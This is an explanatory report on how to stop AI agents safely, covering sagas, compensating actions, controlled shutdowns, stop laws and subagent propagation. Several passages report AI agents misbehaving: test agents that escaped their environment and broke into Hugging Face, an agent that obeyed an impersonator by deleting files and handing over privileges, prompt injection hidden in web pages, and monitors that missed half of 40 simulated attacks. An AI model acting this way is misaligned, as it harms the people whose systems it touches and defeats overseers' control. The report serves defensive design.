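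Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led an agent towards a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The same team designed the workflows and the system, so the result shows that Cordon works on the risks it was built for but probably overstates how well it would work on others. Undoing staged file changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could then continue in all 15 trials. Cordon made little difference to success on ordinary tasks: 90.0 per cent against 87.5 on one benchmark, and 100 per cent either way on another.

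The agent in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) commits its work in smaller pieces. It analyses data in cycles of exploring, running code and checking the result. Only work that passes the check enters the shared workspace and the agent's memory. If the check fails, the agent discards the attempt and retries up to twice. Stopping the agent mid-cycle should therefore leave the workspace as it was after the last successful check.

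On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6 per cent, against 64.0 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the same model. With a stronger model the gap was smaller, at 77.4 against 74.2. In one group of tasks, letting failed attempts into the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0 to 78.3, which suggests that discarding them improves the work itself. But the agent only read and wrote data. Sun and colleagues' definition of atomicity also covers outside actions, which the system should roll back or compensate for where possible, but their experiments don't test any bookings or payments.

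### When the agent can't wait

The drawback of holding effects back is that they happen later, as when an email waits for the end of a task. But the delay is useful because a stop can prevent an effect only while the effect is waiting. If the harness holds an email for ten seconds, the traveller has ten more seconds to change their mind.

The software itself adds little delay. Atomix adds 7.7 microseconds per step, far less than a typical tool call takes. Waiting for human approval adds more. When Cordon asked for approval and always received it, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, about 23 per cent longer. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, tasks ran faster with Cordon than without it, partly because it stopped harmful runs early. Little can be inferred from this about ordinary tasks, for which Chen and colleagues report success rates but not times. One stuck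 agent can also delay others, because Atomix doesn't release an effect until earlier work on the same resource is finished.

A more serious problem arises when the agent needs a real answer to continue. Suppose it must email the hotel to ask whether dogs are allowed before it chooses a room. A notice that the email is queued doesn't help, because the email won't be sent until the task finishes, and the agent can't finish the task without the hotel's reply.

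Atomix solves this for holds and refundable bookings by running reversible actions immediately. The harness has to put the email asking about dogs in a separate transaction and release it before the rest of the task. Mohammadi and colleagues let whoever connects the agent to its tools decide how to divide a task into transactions. They advise grouping only effects that must settle together, usually those from one phase of the agent's work and not a whole long task.

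Each division gives up some of the all-or-nothing guarantee. The email about dogs does little harm if the traveller then presses Stop. But if the agent needs the number of a non-refundable ticket for a visa application, the harness has to buy the ticket before the agent can go on, and a stop during the application can't undo the purchase. The harness could ask the traveller before buying the ticket, because that is the last moment at which Stop can prevent the purchase.

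## What can be undone after an action has gone through?

A hotel will usually cancel a confirmed booking, perhaps for a fee. Database researchers call such a cancellation a compensation. It offsets the effect of an earlier action, but it is a new action that takes time and may fail, and both actions stay in the records.

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, explains the need for compensation with the example of a human travel agent. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but the agent makes separate deals with airlines, car rental companies and hotels, and each deal is binding once it is complete. If the customer cancels, the agent has to arrange a cancellation with each company. Gray compares this to bookkeeping, where the bookkeeper marks a wrong entry and adds another to correct it, rather than erasing the original.

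### Sagas

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) turned the idea into a procedure for database transactions that last hours or days. Such a transaction usually locks the records it uses until it finishes, so other transactions that need those records have to wait. It also raises the chance of a deadlock, in which transactions wait for each other forever. In an analysis they cite, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the size leads to sixteen times as many deadlocks.

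A saga avoids the long locks. It is a long task split into steps T1, T2, ..., Tn, and each step commits by itself and then releases its records. Every step except the last has a compensation, so there are compensations C1 to Cn-1. The system guarantees that one of these sequences runs:

- T1, T2, ..., Tn
- T1, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C1, for some j from 0 to n-1

In a saga, either every step commits, or the system compensates for the steps that did, starting with the latest. The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once it commits.

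Undoing steps in reverse order matters when later steps build on earlier ones. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace's survey of research on compensation, gives the example of a bookshop that takes books out of stock and packs them. If the sale falls through, the shop has to unpack the books before it can return them to stock.

The traveller's trip could be a saga with four steps: hold the flight (T1), book the hotel (T2), rent the car (T3) and send the confirmation email (T4). The compensating actions are C1, which releases the seat, C2, which cancels the room for 40 euros, and C3, which cancels the car. Suppose the traveller presses Stop after the hotel has confirmed, but before the car request goes out. The system has already run T1 and T2, so it runs C2 and then C1. This meets the saga's guarantee, but the traveller has no trip and has paid 40 euros to cancel the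 room.

The "abort-saga" command in Garcia-Molina and Salem's system works much like a Stop button. The system writes the command in its log so that a crash can't interrupt the stop unnoticed. It then aborts the step in progress, restores the values that step had changed, and runs the compensations for the committed steps. Each step specified its compensation, with any required inputs, when it committed, so the system doesn't have to work out how to offset it. Gray had proposed the same arrangement.

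This procedure works only if the system can determine which steps committed. A database does this by settling every unfinished transaction before it starts compensating. The harness can't settle the unanswered hotel booking, and it has no confirmation number to cancel it with. If it followed the reverse order strictly, it would also have to keep the flight hold until the hotel replied, even though releasing the seat doesn't depend on the room.

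Garcia-Molina and Salem also allow steps to run in parallel. A process can start other processes, and an abort ends all of them before any compensation runs. The system then compensates for a process's steps first, and for the steps that preceded the start of that process afterward. It can compensate for steps on separate branches in either order. If the harness held the flight and then started a subagent to rent the car, it would respond to an abort by canceling the car before the flight.

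### Going back or going on

Running compensations is called backward recovery. A system can also use forward recovery, which means finishing the missing steps. To do this, it needs a save-point, a stored copy of the program's state from which it can resume. If the system took a save-point after T1 and crashed after T2, it can run C2, reload the saved state and continue by running T2 again.

A system never has to compensate for anything if it makes a save-point before every step and each step eventually succeeds when retried. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest this for a bank that calculates interest on all its accounts. A failure on one account doesn't affect the others, and nobody would want the bank to take back the interest it has already paid.

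If the harness crashes halfway through booking the trip, the traveller probably wants it to go on. If the traveller pressed Stop, they probably don't. But they may not want everything cancelled either. Someone who stops the agent because it is about to rent the wrong car may be happy with the flight and the room. A saga treats any partial result as undesirable, so it has no outcome that keeps these two bookings and leaves out the rest. (Whether an emergency stop should set off any compensation is a decision in its own right.)

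### Why compensation is not reversal

A database can roll back a change that nobody else has seen, leaving no evidence of the change or of its removal. Colombo and Pace contrast this with a bank transfer. Even if the bank returns the money without a fee, the account still shows both the original transfer and the refund.

Restoring the old state may also do damage. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations and a saga adds one. Other customers then add four, making 105. If the compensation put the number back to 100, it would wipe out the other four reservations. It should subtract one, which leaves 104. Gray notes that this works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order, but says nobody knows how far the method generalises.

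Subtracting one corrects the count, but other people may have acted on the number in the meantime. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz proposed a test for this in 1990, which Colombo and Pace describe. Take a transaction T and its compensation C. Let D be the transactions that depend on T, meaning that they use values T can write. A history is a sequence of transactions, treated as a function from the state before it to the state after it. Let X be a history made up of T, C and the transactions in D, and let Y be a history with only those in D. T and C are sound if, for every starting state *s*,

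X(*s*) = Y(*s*)

In other words, the transactions that depend on T turn out the same whether T ran and C offset it, or T never ran.

Suppose a hotel has two rooms left. The traveller's agent books one, another guest books the other, and the agent cancels, leaving one room free. One room would also be free if the agent had never booked, so the two results are equal. Now suppose the hotel has only one room left. The agent books it, the hotel turns the guest away, the guest goes elsewhere, and the agent cancels. The room is free, but without the agent's booking the guest would have had it. The cancellation is therefore not sound, even if the agent carries it out correctly, because the two results have to be equal for every starting state.

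The cancellation with a 40-euro fee also fails the test if the state includes the traveller's bank balance. Colombo and Pace report that Caires and colleagues (2008) relaxed the requirement, so that the states need only be equivalent by a definition the designer chooses. If the designer treats states that differ only in the traveller's balance as equivalent, a cancellation with a fee could pass. But a screen that displayed "undone" by this standard would not show that the traveller had lost 40 euros.

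The formal proofs that Colombo and Pace review also assume that every compensation succeeds. Many assume that it exactly reverses the original action, which Colombo and Pace say is rarely true in practice. The proofs are still useful for checking that a system runs the right compensations in the right order, but they can't show that a hotel, for example, will return the money.

### When the compensation fails

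The rental company's cancellation service may be down, or the program that calls it may contain a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that repeating a faulty compensation will probably produce the same error, which leaves the system "stuck". They suggest having the system try a second, differently written version. Otherwise a programmer has to repair the compensation while the saga waits. They admit that manual repair isn't elegant but call it practical, since a waiting saga holds no locks and so hardly delays anyone else.

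Delay can do more harm in a travel booking than in a database. If the hotel allows cheap cancellation only until midnight, a repair the next morning comes too late. The harness therefore has to alert a person as soon as a cancellation fails. Gray's last resort is a compensation that merely sends a human the message "Help, I can't handle this".

The reply to a cancellation can get lost, like the reply to a booking, and the harness may then have to repeat the request. Gray requires that undoing something twice does no harm, and suggests version or sequence numbers so that the system can recognise an operation it has already undone. Repeating "cancel booking 123" is normally safe, but repeating "refund 40 euros" may pay out twice.

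### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

Some effects have no compensation. Gray calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it once it is done, and gives cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples of devices that carry out such actions. Gray also uses the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string in the Labyrinth and followed it back out after killing the Minotaur. The string was a log that let Theseus undo the journey but not the killing.

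The effects of an agent's actions fall into three groups, depending on how much a later action can undo. An effect is reversible if a later action can restore everything the user cares about without significant loss. It is compensable if a later action can offset the main effect but leaves a fee, a delay or some other loss. It is irreversible if no later action can offset the main effect.

| Effect | Class | What the harness can do later | What remains |
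|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable flight hold | Reversible | Release the seat | A record of the hold |
| Hotel booking | Compensable at a cost | Cancel the room | A fee of 40 euros |
| Confirmation email | Irreversible | Send a correction | The recipient may have read and acted on the first email |

The car rental's class depends on the company's terms, and it may change with time. A room may be free to cancel until the day before arrival and cost the full price after that. So a label on the tool, such as "booking: reversible", isn't always enough. The harness also needs the terms of the particular booking and the date they change.

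An action's class also depends on whose losses count. Releasing the flight hold restores everything for the traveller, but someone else may have wanted that seat and paid more for a later flight.

### Irreversible steps go last

The saga guarantee limits where an irreversible step can go. If the system may have to turn back after any step but the last, each of those steps needs a compensation. A saga can therefore contain at most one irreversible step, and it has to be the last step, Tn.

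Suppose the harness sends the confirmation email before it rents the car, and the rental company has no cars left. The harness can't finish the trip as planned and can't take back the email, so neither of the permitted sequences is possible. If the harness sends the email last, it can offset every completed step when a company refuses a booking or the agent is stopped before then.

A task with two irreversible steps also needs forward recovery. After the first of them, the system can no longer undo the whole task, so every remaining step must be one that will eventually succeed if retried. If the trip includes a non-refundable ticket and an email, the harness should buy the ticket first, because the ticket may sell out, but a mail server that is down now will probably accept the email later.

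Gray applies the rule to whole transactions by deferring every real action until the transaction has committed. The system logs these actions and numbers them so that it can discard duplicates if it restarts after a crash. Atomix's email queue follows the same principle.

The order of the compensable steps affects how much a stop costs. Suppose that out of every 100 trips, the agent is stopped in five after the first booking, five after the second and five after the third. If it books the hotel first, the traveller pays the 40-euro fee in 15 of the 100 trips, an average of 6 euros per trip. If it books the hotel third, the traveller pays the fee in five, an average of 2 euros. This is a reason to leave steps that are expensive to undo until late.

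But a step that often fails should come early, before there is much to offset. Suppose the hotel refuses one request in ten and charges 40 euros to cancel, while the rental company refuses one in a hundred and charges 10 euros. If the harness books the hotel first, it pays the hotel's fee when the hotel accepts and the rental company refuses, which costs 0.36 euros per trip on average. If it books the car first, it pays the rental company's fee when the rental company accepts and the hotel refuses, which costs 0.99 euros on average. So the hotel should come first here, although its fee is four times as high.

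### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of agents. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. A language model drafts itineraries, and the user picks one. The system then turns that itinerary into five bookings, each with a cancellation as its compensation. If a booking fails, the system cancels those already made, and the model revises the affected part of the plan for the user to approve.

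Chang and Geng say that models lose track of earlier facts in long tasks, so they store the details that a cancellation needs, such as confirmation numbers, deadlines and the links between bookings, outside the model. They tested this in March 2025 on four scheduling problems, using Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and GPT-o1 for comparison. In one problem, Pat has to drive to an airport to collect friends before a wedding, and an accident slows traffic near the airport at 1:00 pm. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat leave for the airport after 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40.

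A model that makes this mistake could also cancel a booking that doesn't exist or forget one that does, so the example supports keeping a log outside the model. It is weaker evidence for SagaLLM's compensations. The trip to Germany only illustrates the design, and the tests involved rearranging schedules, not cancelling real bookings. Chang and Geng present worked cases without success rates.

### Robust Agent Compensation

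*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds compensation to existing agents without changing their code. RAC intercepts every tool call and records it in a log. If a call fails, RAC first retries it, unless the error looks permanent. It then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it goes through the log in reverse order and compensates for every completed call. Finally, it tells the agent what happened.

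RAC looks for a tool's compensation first in the developer's settings, then in a label that the tool's author can attach to the tool's description. The label on "book flight", for instance, would name "cancel flight". If RAC finds neither, it uses a language model to choose a compensation. It may also use the model to choose which part of the booking's reply to pass to the cancellation, such as the confirmation number.

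Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent built with the LangGraph framework, the same agent with instructions on how to recover from failures, and SagaLLM. They couldn't get the published SagaLLM code to work and repaired it themselves, so its results may not reflect what Chang and Geng intended. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In simulated airline customer service, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent for the plain agent. The benchmark also counts a run as a success if the agent declines the task and leaves no side effects. Success and completion rates differed most clearly in the telecom tasks, where SagaLLM succeeded in 100 per cent of runs but completed only 2 per cent of the tasks. RAC scored 99 per cent on both measures.

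Perera and colleagues also wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each task three times. In the last task, which is the closest to stopping an agent halfway, the agent has to book flights for three people. The third booking always fails, and the agent must then cancel the other two.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
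| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third flight booking fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC did best, but three runs per task is a small sample. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, RAC and the plain agent both succeeded in all three runs of the task that involved permanent failures, but every system, including RAC, failed all three runs of the flight task. Perera and colleagues suspect that the stronger model hallucinated. Whatever the cause, RAC's results depend on the model, even though a conventional program carries out the rollback.

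A system can also compensate far more often than necessary. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in the task with permanent failures, it replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. At 40 euros each, those would have cost 1.36 million euros.

RAC has gaps that matter when a user stops an agent. It reacts to errors and timeouts, and none of the tests involved a user pressing Stop. It rolls back everything, so a traveller couldn't keep the flight and cancel only the hotel. In the published pseudocode, a failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report, which would leave any earlier bookings in place. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless operations, such as printing text to a screen, have no opposite, and raising an error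 each time would interrupt normal work. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC would treat it as harmless.

### Who should write the compensation?

Gray, like Garcia-Molina and Salem, wants the compensation to be fixed by the time a step commits. The system can then run it after a crash, when the program that took the step may no longer be working. Garcia-Molina and Salem discuss storing the compensation's code in the database so that a failure can't destroy it.

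Perera and colleagues object that agents choose their actions as they go, and that no developer can write recovery code for every path. They also criticise SagaLLM for relying on a model to find the compensations and their inputs, because the model may hallucinate. Their system uses compensations from developers and tool authors when they exist, and uses a model when they don't.

The objection about unpredictable paths is weaker than it looks because RAC's log records which steps the agent took and in what order. The tool's author only has to specify that "cancel flight" offsets "book flight", without predicting when an agent will book one. Tool authors also know details that a model can only infer from a description, such as whether "cancel" refunds the ticket or only gives up the seat.

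The case for using a model is that many tools come without this information, and a fixed pair doesn't suit every situation. If the agent has sent a client the wrong price, the best remedy might be to send a correction, phone the client or honour the price, and no tool author can write that correction in advance.

RAC's experiments give some support to letting a model match tools with their compensations. A model chose the compensations in most of the experiments. In seven tasks, Perera and colleagues also tried a version with pairs specified by hand, and both versions succeeded in every run. However, the agents already had the tools needed for cancelling, so the model only had to pick a compensation, not invent one. The comparison also leaves out the flight task, where choosing the right cancellation mattered most. For one other task, the paper reports three successes out of three for RAC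 in one place and one out of three in another.

A model could instead propose the compensation before the agent takes the step. The harness could then check that the cancellation tool exists, look up the fee and record both with the booking. If the traveller pressed Stop, the harness could cancel the booking without calling the model again. If the model found no compensation, the harness could treat the step as irreversible and either leave it until last or ask the traveller before going ahead.

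## Should the agent be cut off at once or brought to a safe state?

Someone who presses Stop wants the agent to do nothing more, but may also want its unfinished work cleaned up. These wishes conflict because cleaning up takes further action, such as sending a hotel another request to cancel a room. A stop that forbids all further action leaves the unfinished work as it is, while allowing cleanup means that some program must keep acting on outside systems, with working passwords, after the user has said stop.

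### The case for cutting the agent off

The agent may have caused the problem by misunderstanding its instructions or by reading a web page in which an attacker hid new ones. An agent that booked a hotel in the wrong city because it confused two names could also cancel the wrong booking, so it is a poor choice for the repair work.

A cut-off also works when the people using it don't know where the agent came from. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A plan for winding the agents down carefully would not have helped Hugging Face, which didn't know whose they were.

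OpenAI has since made pausing the default. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a monitoring system alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. They have to pause the activity unless they find within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants to automate shutdowns in severe cases.

Monitors also miss many bad actions. Scribner reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks were never caught in ten trials and only eight were caught every time. If a monitor flags one bad action, it may have missed others, so nobody can assume the rest of the agent's work is sound.

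### The case for a controlled stop

Half-finished work can do more harm than work that is finished or undone, and sometimes the stop itself causes the harm. Perez describes the July 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. A train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope overnight, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

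Software can also be in a state that is safe only while a program manages it. An agent might open a company's firewall for a minute to transfer some data. If someone cuts the agent off during that minute, the firewall stays open.

Passenger alarms on trains allow for a controlled stop. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. But passengers need to know that the alarm has worked. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, someone who presses Stop and sees that an agent's software is still running might close the laptop and interrupt the clean-up.

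### Two stops compared

Suppose an online shop has an agent move 10,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. Each minute, the agent copies a batch of 1,000 records to the new table and deletes them from the old one in a single transaction. Someone presses Stop after six and a half minutes. The database rolls back the unfinished batch, which leaves 6,000 records in the new table and 4,000 in the old one. The website reads only the old table, so 6,000 customers can't log in.

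After an immediate cut-off, they stay locked out until a person works out what happened, which could take hours. Moving the other 4,000 records and switching the website over would take about four minutes, and moving the 6,000 back would take six. Finishing is faster, but if somebody pressed Stop because the agent was mixing up addresses, finishing would spoil more records. Moving the records back instead would put wrong addresses in the old table, unless the shop kept a copy of the originals. The best choice depends on why the person pressed Stop, and the agent can't tell that from a button press. If the shop has a good backup, moving the records back is the safer default, because the shop already knows its website works with the old table.

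The shop could avoid this choice by having the agent copy the records without deleting any, and switching the website to the new table in one step at the end. A cut-off before the switch would then leave the website working as before. The harm from an immediate cut-off therefore depends partly on how the work was arranged.

The traveller loses less from a cut-off. The flight hold expires by itself and the email can't be recalled, so only the hotel and the rental car need attention. Suppose the hotel did book the room, and cancelling costs 40 euros before midnight and the full 200 euros after. If the traveller pressed Stop at noon, a program that cancelled the room immediately would save nothing over cancelling later that day, and the traveller might have wanted to keep the room.

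At five to midnight, with the traveller out of reach, the program has to guess whether they still want the room. Cancelling costs 40 euros whether they want it or not, while keeping it wastes 200 euros if they don't. Leaving aside the trouble of finding another room, cancelling is cheaper on average unless the chance that the traveller wants this one is above 80 per cent. A program that cleans up after a stop should therefore act on what can't wait and leave the rest for the user to decide, rather than automatically reversing everything as a saga does.

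### How machines stop

Engineers face the same choice when stopping motors. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives the definitions as a robot maker uses them, and wenglor's *Stop Category* identifies which are suitable when there is danger. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for an agent.

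| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | For use in danger? | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Off | Yes | Revoke its passwords and end the harness |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | Off | Yes | Clean up, then revoke its passwords |
| 2 | The machine stops under control | On | No | Pause it, ready to continue |

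Cutting the power doesn't stop a machine at once. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts down. A motor without power also can't help brake. In *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, one safety stop defaults to category 1, in which the motors brake the robot and the controller cuts their power after about one second.

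Requests that an agent has already sent continue after it is cut off. Revoking its passwords prevents new requests, but if no other program has access, it also prevents anyone from cancelling the old ones quickly.

Under the standard, the designer chooses each machine's stop category based on a risk assessment, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. Categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off, but category 1 allows some time for braking first.

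A chemical plant needs a longer procedure. Perez explains that an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process controls, causing a runaway reaction or a gas leak. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown sequence in advance. An automatic safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Many of these systems are designed so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state.

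Attackers can target the safety system itself. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was designed to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered the malware, called Triton, only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Plant engineers know in advance which equipment they will have to shut down. For an agent, the harness's log has to determine the order of the clean-up, and the compensating actions prepared for each tool have to provide the steps.

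### What a safe state could mean for an agent

An agent is in a *safe state* if it cannot trigger new effects and everything it has left unfinished can wait until a person is due to deal with it. That person also needs records showing what is unfinished and the deadline for acting on it.

Being in a safe state is different from being stopped in the "settled" sense, which requires knowing the outcome of every request. The shop knows exactly which records its agent moved, but the agent is not in a safe state, because 6,000 customers can't log in. The traveller's agent can be in a safe state even if nobody knows yet whether the hotel booked the room, as long as someone will find out before midnight.

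### Block first, then clean up

A controlled stop doesn't have to rely on the agent. A harness could respond to Stop as follows:

1. It blocks all new effects from the agent and its subagents, and tells the user that it has received the stop.
2. A fixed program, with no language model in it, reads the log and asks outside services about any unanswered requests.
3. The program runs clean-up steps that developers prepared in advance, but only where waiting would make things worse.
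4. When a time limit runs out, or the user presses Stop again, the harness revokes the program's access too and lists what remains.
5. The agent stays stopped until a person makes a separate decision to resume.

The block comes first because otherwise the agent could create new work while the program cleaned up, for example by rebooking a hotel room the program had just cancelled. But blocking can also prevent the agent from closing a firewall it has opened, so the harness should record "close the firewall" as a clean-up step before it lets the agent open the firewall.

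Developers can test a fixed program before anyone needs it, and text on a web page can't change what it does. Perez mentions an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. It shut itself down, but also deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A fixed program whose password works only for the listed steps could not delete those files or hand over those privileges. It also could not write a tactful correction to a client, so such tasks have to wait for a person.

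Prepared clean-up steps are dangerous if the agent can write them. An attacker who takes control of the agent could make it record "delete the backups" as the clean-up step for a harmless action, and pressing Stop would then delete the backups. If a model proposes clean-up steps, the harness should accept only narrow ones, such as cancelling a booking that the same run made.

The time limit has to depend on the task. Moving the shop's records back takes six minutes, so a five-minute limit would leave 1,000 customers locked out. The program should therefore check that it has enough time before it starts moving them. The hotel may take up to five minutes to answer. Ten minutes would probably be enough for either task, whereas a robot arm needs about a second.

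The decision to resume has to be separate from the clean-up, because a successful clean-up doesn't show that anyone has fixed the cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration made this distinction when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. Perez notes that it lifted the order only once it had specified the corrections that every aircraft needed before flying again.

The main objection to this design is that it adds software that can fail and a password that an attacker can steal. An agent that only reads and summarises documents leaves nothing to clean up, so the extra parts aren't worth having. If an attacker may have altered the log, the extra parts could also do harm, because the program might act on false records. In both cases the time limit can be zero, which cuts the agent off at once. A longer limit makes sense only if the unfinished work would get worse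 on its own and the harness keeps the log and the clean-up steps where the agent can't change them.

### What laws require

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a controlled stop. The provider of a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to interrupt it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". On a natural reading, a stop button that left 6,000 customers locked out would not comply. But as Perez notes, the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. It also gives no public authority the power to use the button. Separately, the organisation using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

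These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that books holidays would probably not be high-risk.

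Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer or provider to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency might ask for one that doesn't exist. Perez doubts that the provision would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation, but adds no power to stop a running system.

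A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest AI companies to be able to take four measures:

- stop inference, which means that the model produces no more output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

None of these would cancel the traveller's hotel room. If the company stopped inference, a fixed clean-up program could still run, but an agent responsible for its own clean-up could not.

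The bill would make the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring gradual measures, such as slowing a system down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. An audit would then check this. But the bill doesn't require anyone to find out which of the agents' outside actions remain unfinished, and Perez notes that it sets no conditions for resuming.

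It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction or unintended conduct that kills ten people. Ignoring the order could cost a company $20 million a day.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered that breach, which began inside a structured test of an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

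Perez compared 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop a system or service in only seven: the EU AI Act, the two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU Act, Korea's emergency shutdown provision and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others require stopping a service or its use. None of the seven specifies the order of steps for a stop.

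The figure of seven in 40 comes from a list that includes thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, four technical standards and five sets of company policies or commitments, most of which nobody would expect to contain a legally binding stop.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied real incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read the reports on 1,400 incidents and recorded whether anything had stopped the system and, if not, whether something could have. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only a minor part, leaving 1,213. In 972, or about 80 per cent, nothing had stopped the system.

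Companies withdrawing their own systems accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for the other 32.

Perez's "no stop" cases include some in which the harm was over before anyone shut the system down. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then continued its patrol, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. The database collects cases that went wrong, so it may miss those in which someone stopped an agent in time and nothing happened. The share of all dangerous situations in which nobody stops the system could therefore be well below 80 per cent.

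The two models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in 80 per cent of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 per cent. Since most incidents had no stop, they would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. Perez settled some disagreements by personal review and others by rules fixed in advance, and assumed in the rest that a stop had occurred. Assuming no stop in those cases would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86 per cent. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the coding of five.

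The total of 80 per cent therefore describes the database fairly reliably, but the reasons for the missing stops are less certain. Perez found 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, and 506 of these lacked legal authority rather than technology. But many of the 506 involved deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms, which the coding rules counted as legal gaps.

The pattern reverses for systems that act by themselves over several steps. Among cases where a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technical means and five lacked the legal authority. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents.

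## How does a stop reach subagents, and how is it known that all have stopped?

When the traveller presses Stop, the message takes 0.3 seconds to reach the subagent, so the subagent still sends the car rental request at 10.2 seconds. A faster connection would shorten this delay but not eliminate it. The harness receives a record of the request if the subagent lists it when acknowledging the stop.

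Suppose that, also at 10.2 seconds, the subagent starts its own agent on another machine to buy insurance for the car. The start message takes 0.3 seconds, so the insurance agent begins work at 10.5. By 10.6 the harness has an acknowledgement from every agent on its list. But the list dates from 10.0, before the insurance agent existed, so the screen would show "Stopped" while that agent was still trying to buy insurance.

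*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a manager model that splits a task among up to four subagents, each with its own virtual machine. In the paper's travel example, subagents look up hotel reviews and flights in parallel. On one set of long web tasks, the median run took 110 minutes, so a user may well want to stop a run partway through. The manager can cancel a running subagent, but each cancellation counts toward a limit of ten plan edits per task. A user's Stop should work even when the manager has reached that limit.

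### No parent ends before its children

Structured concurrency is a programming rule under which a task can't finish until everything it started has finished. Applied to a stop, it means that each agent does the following:

1. It starts nothing more.
2. It passes the stop on to every agent it has started.
3. It waits for all of them to acknowledge, then acknowledges to its own parent.

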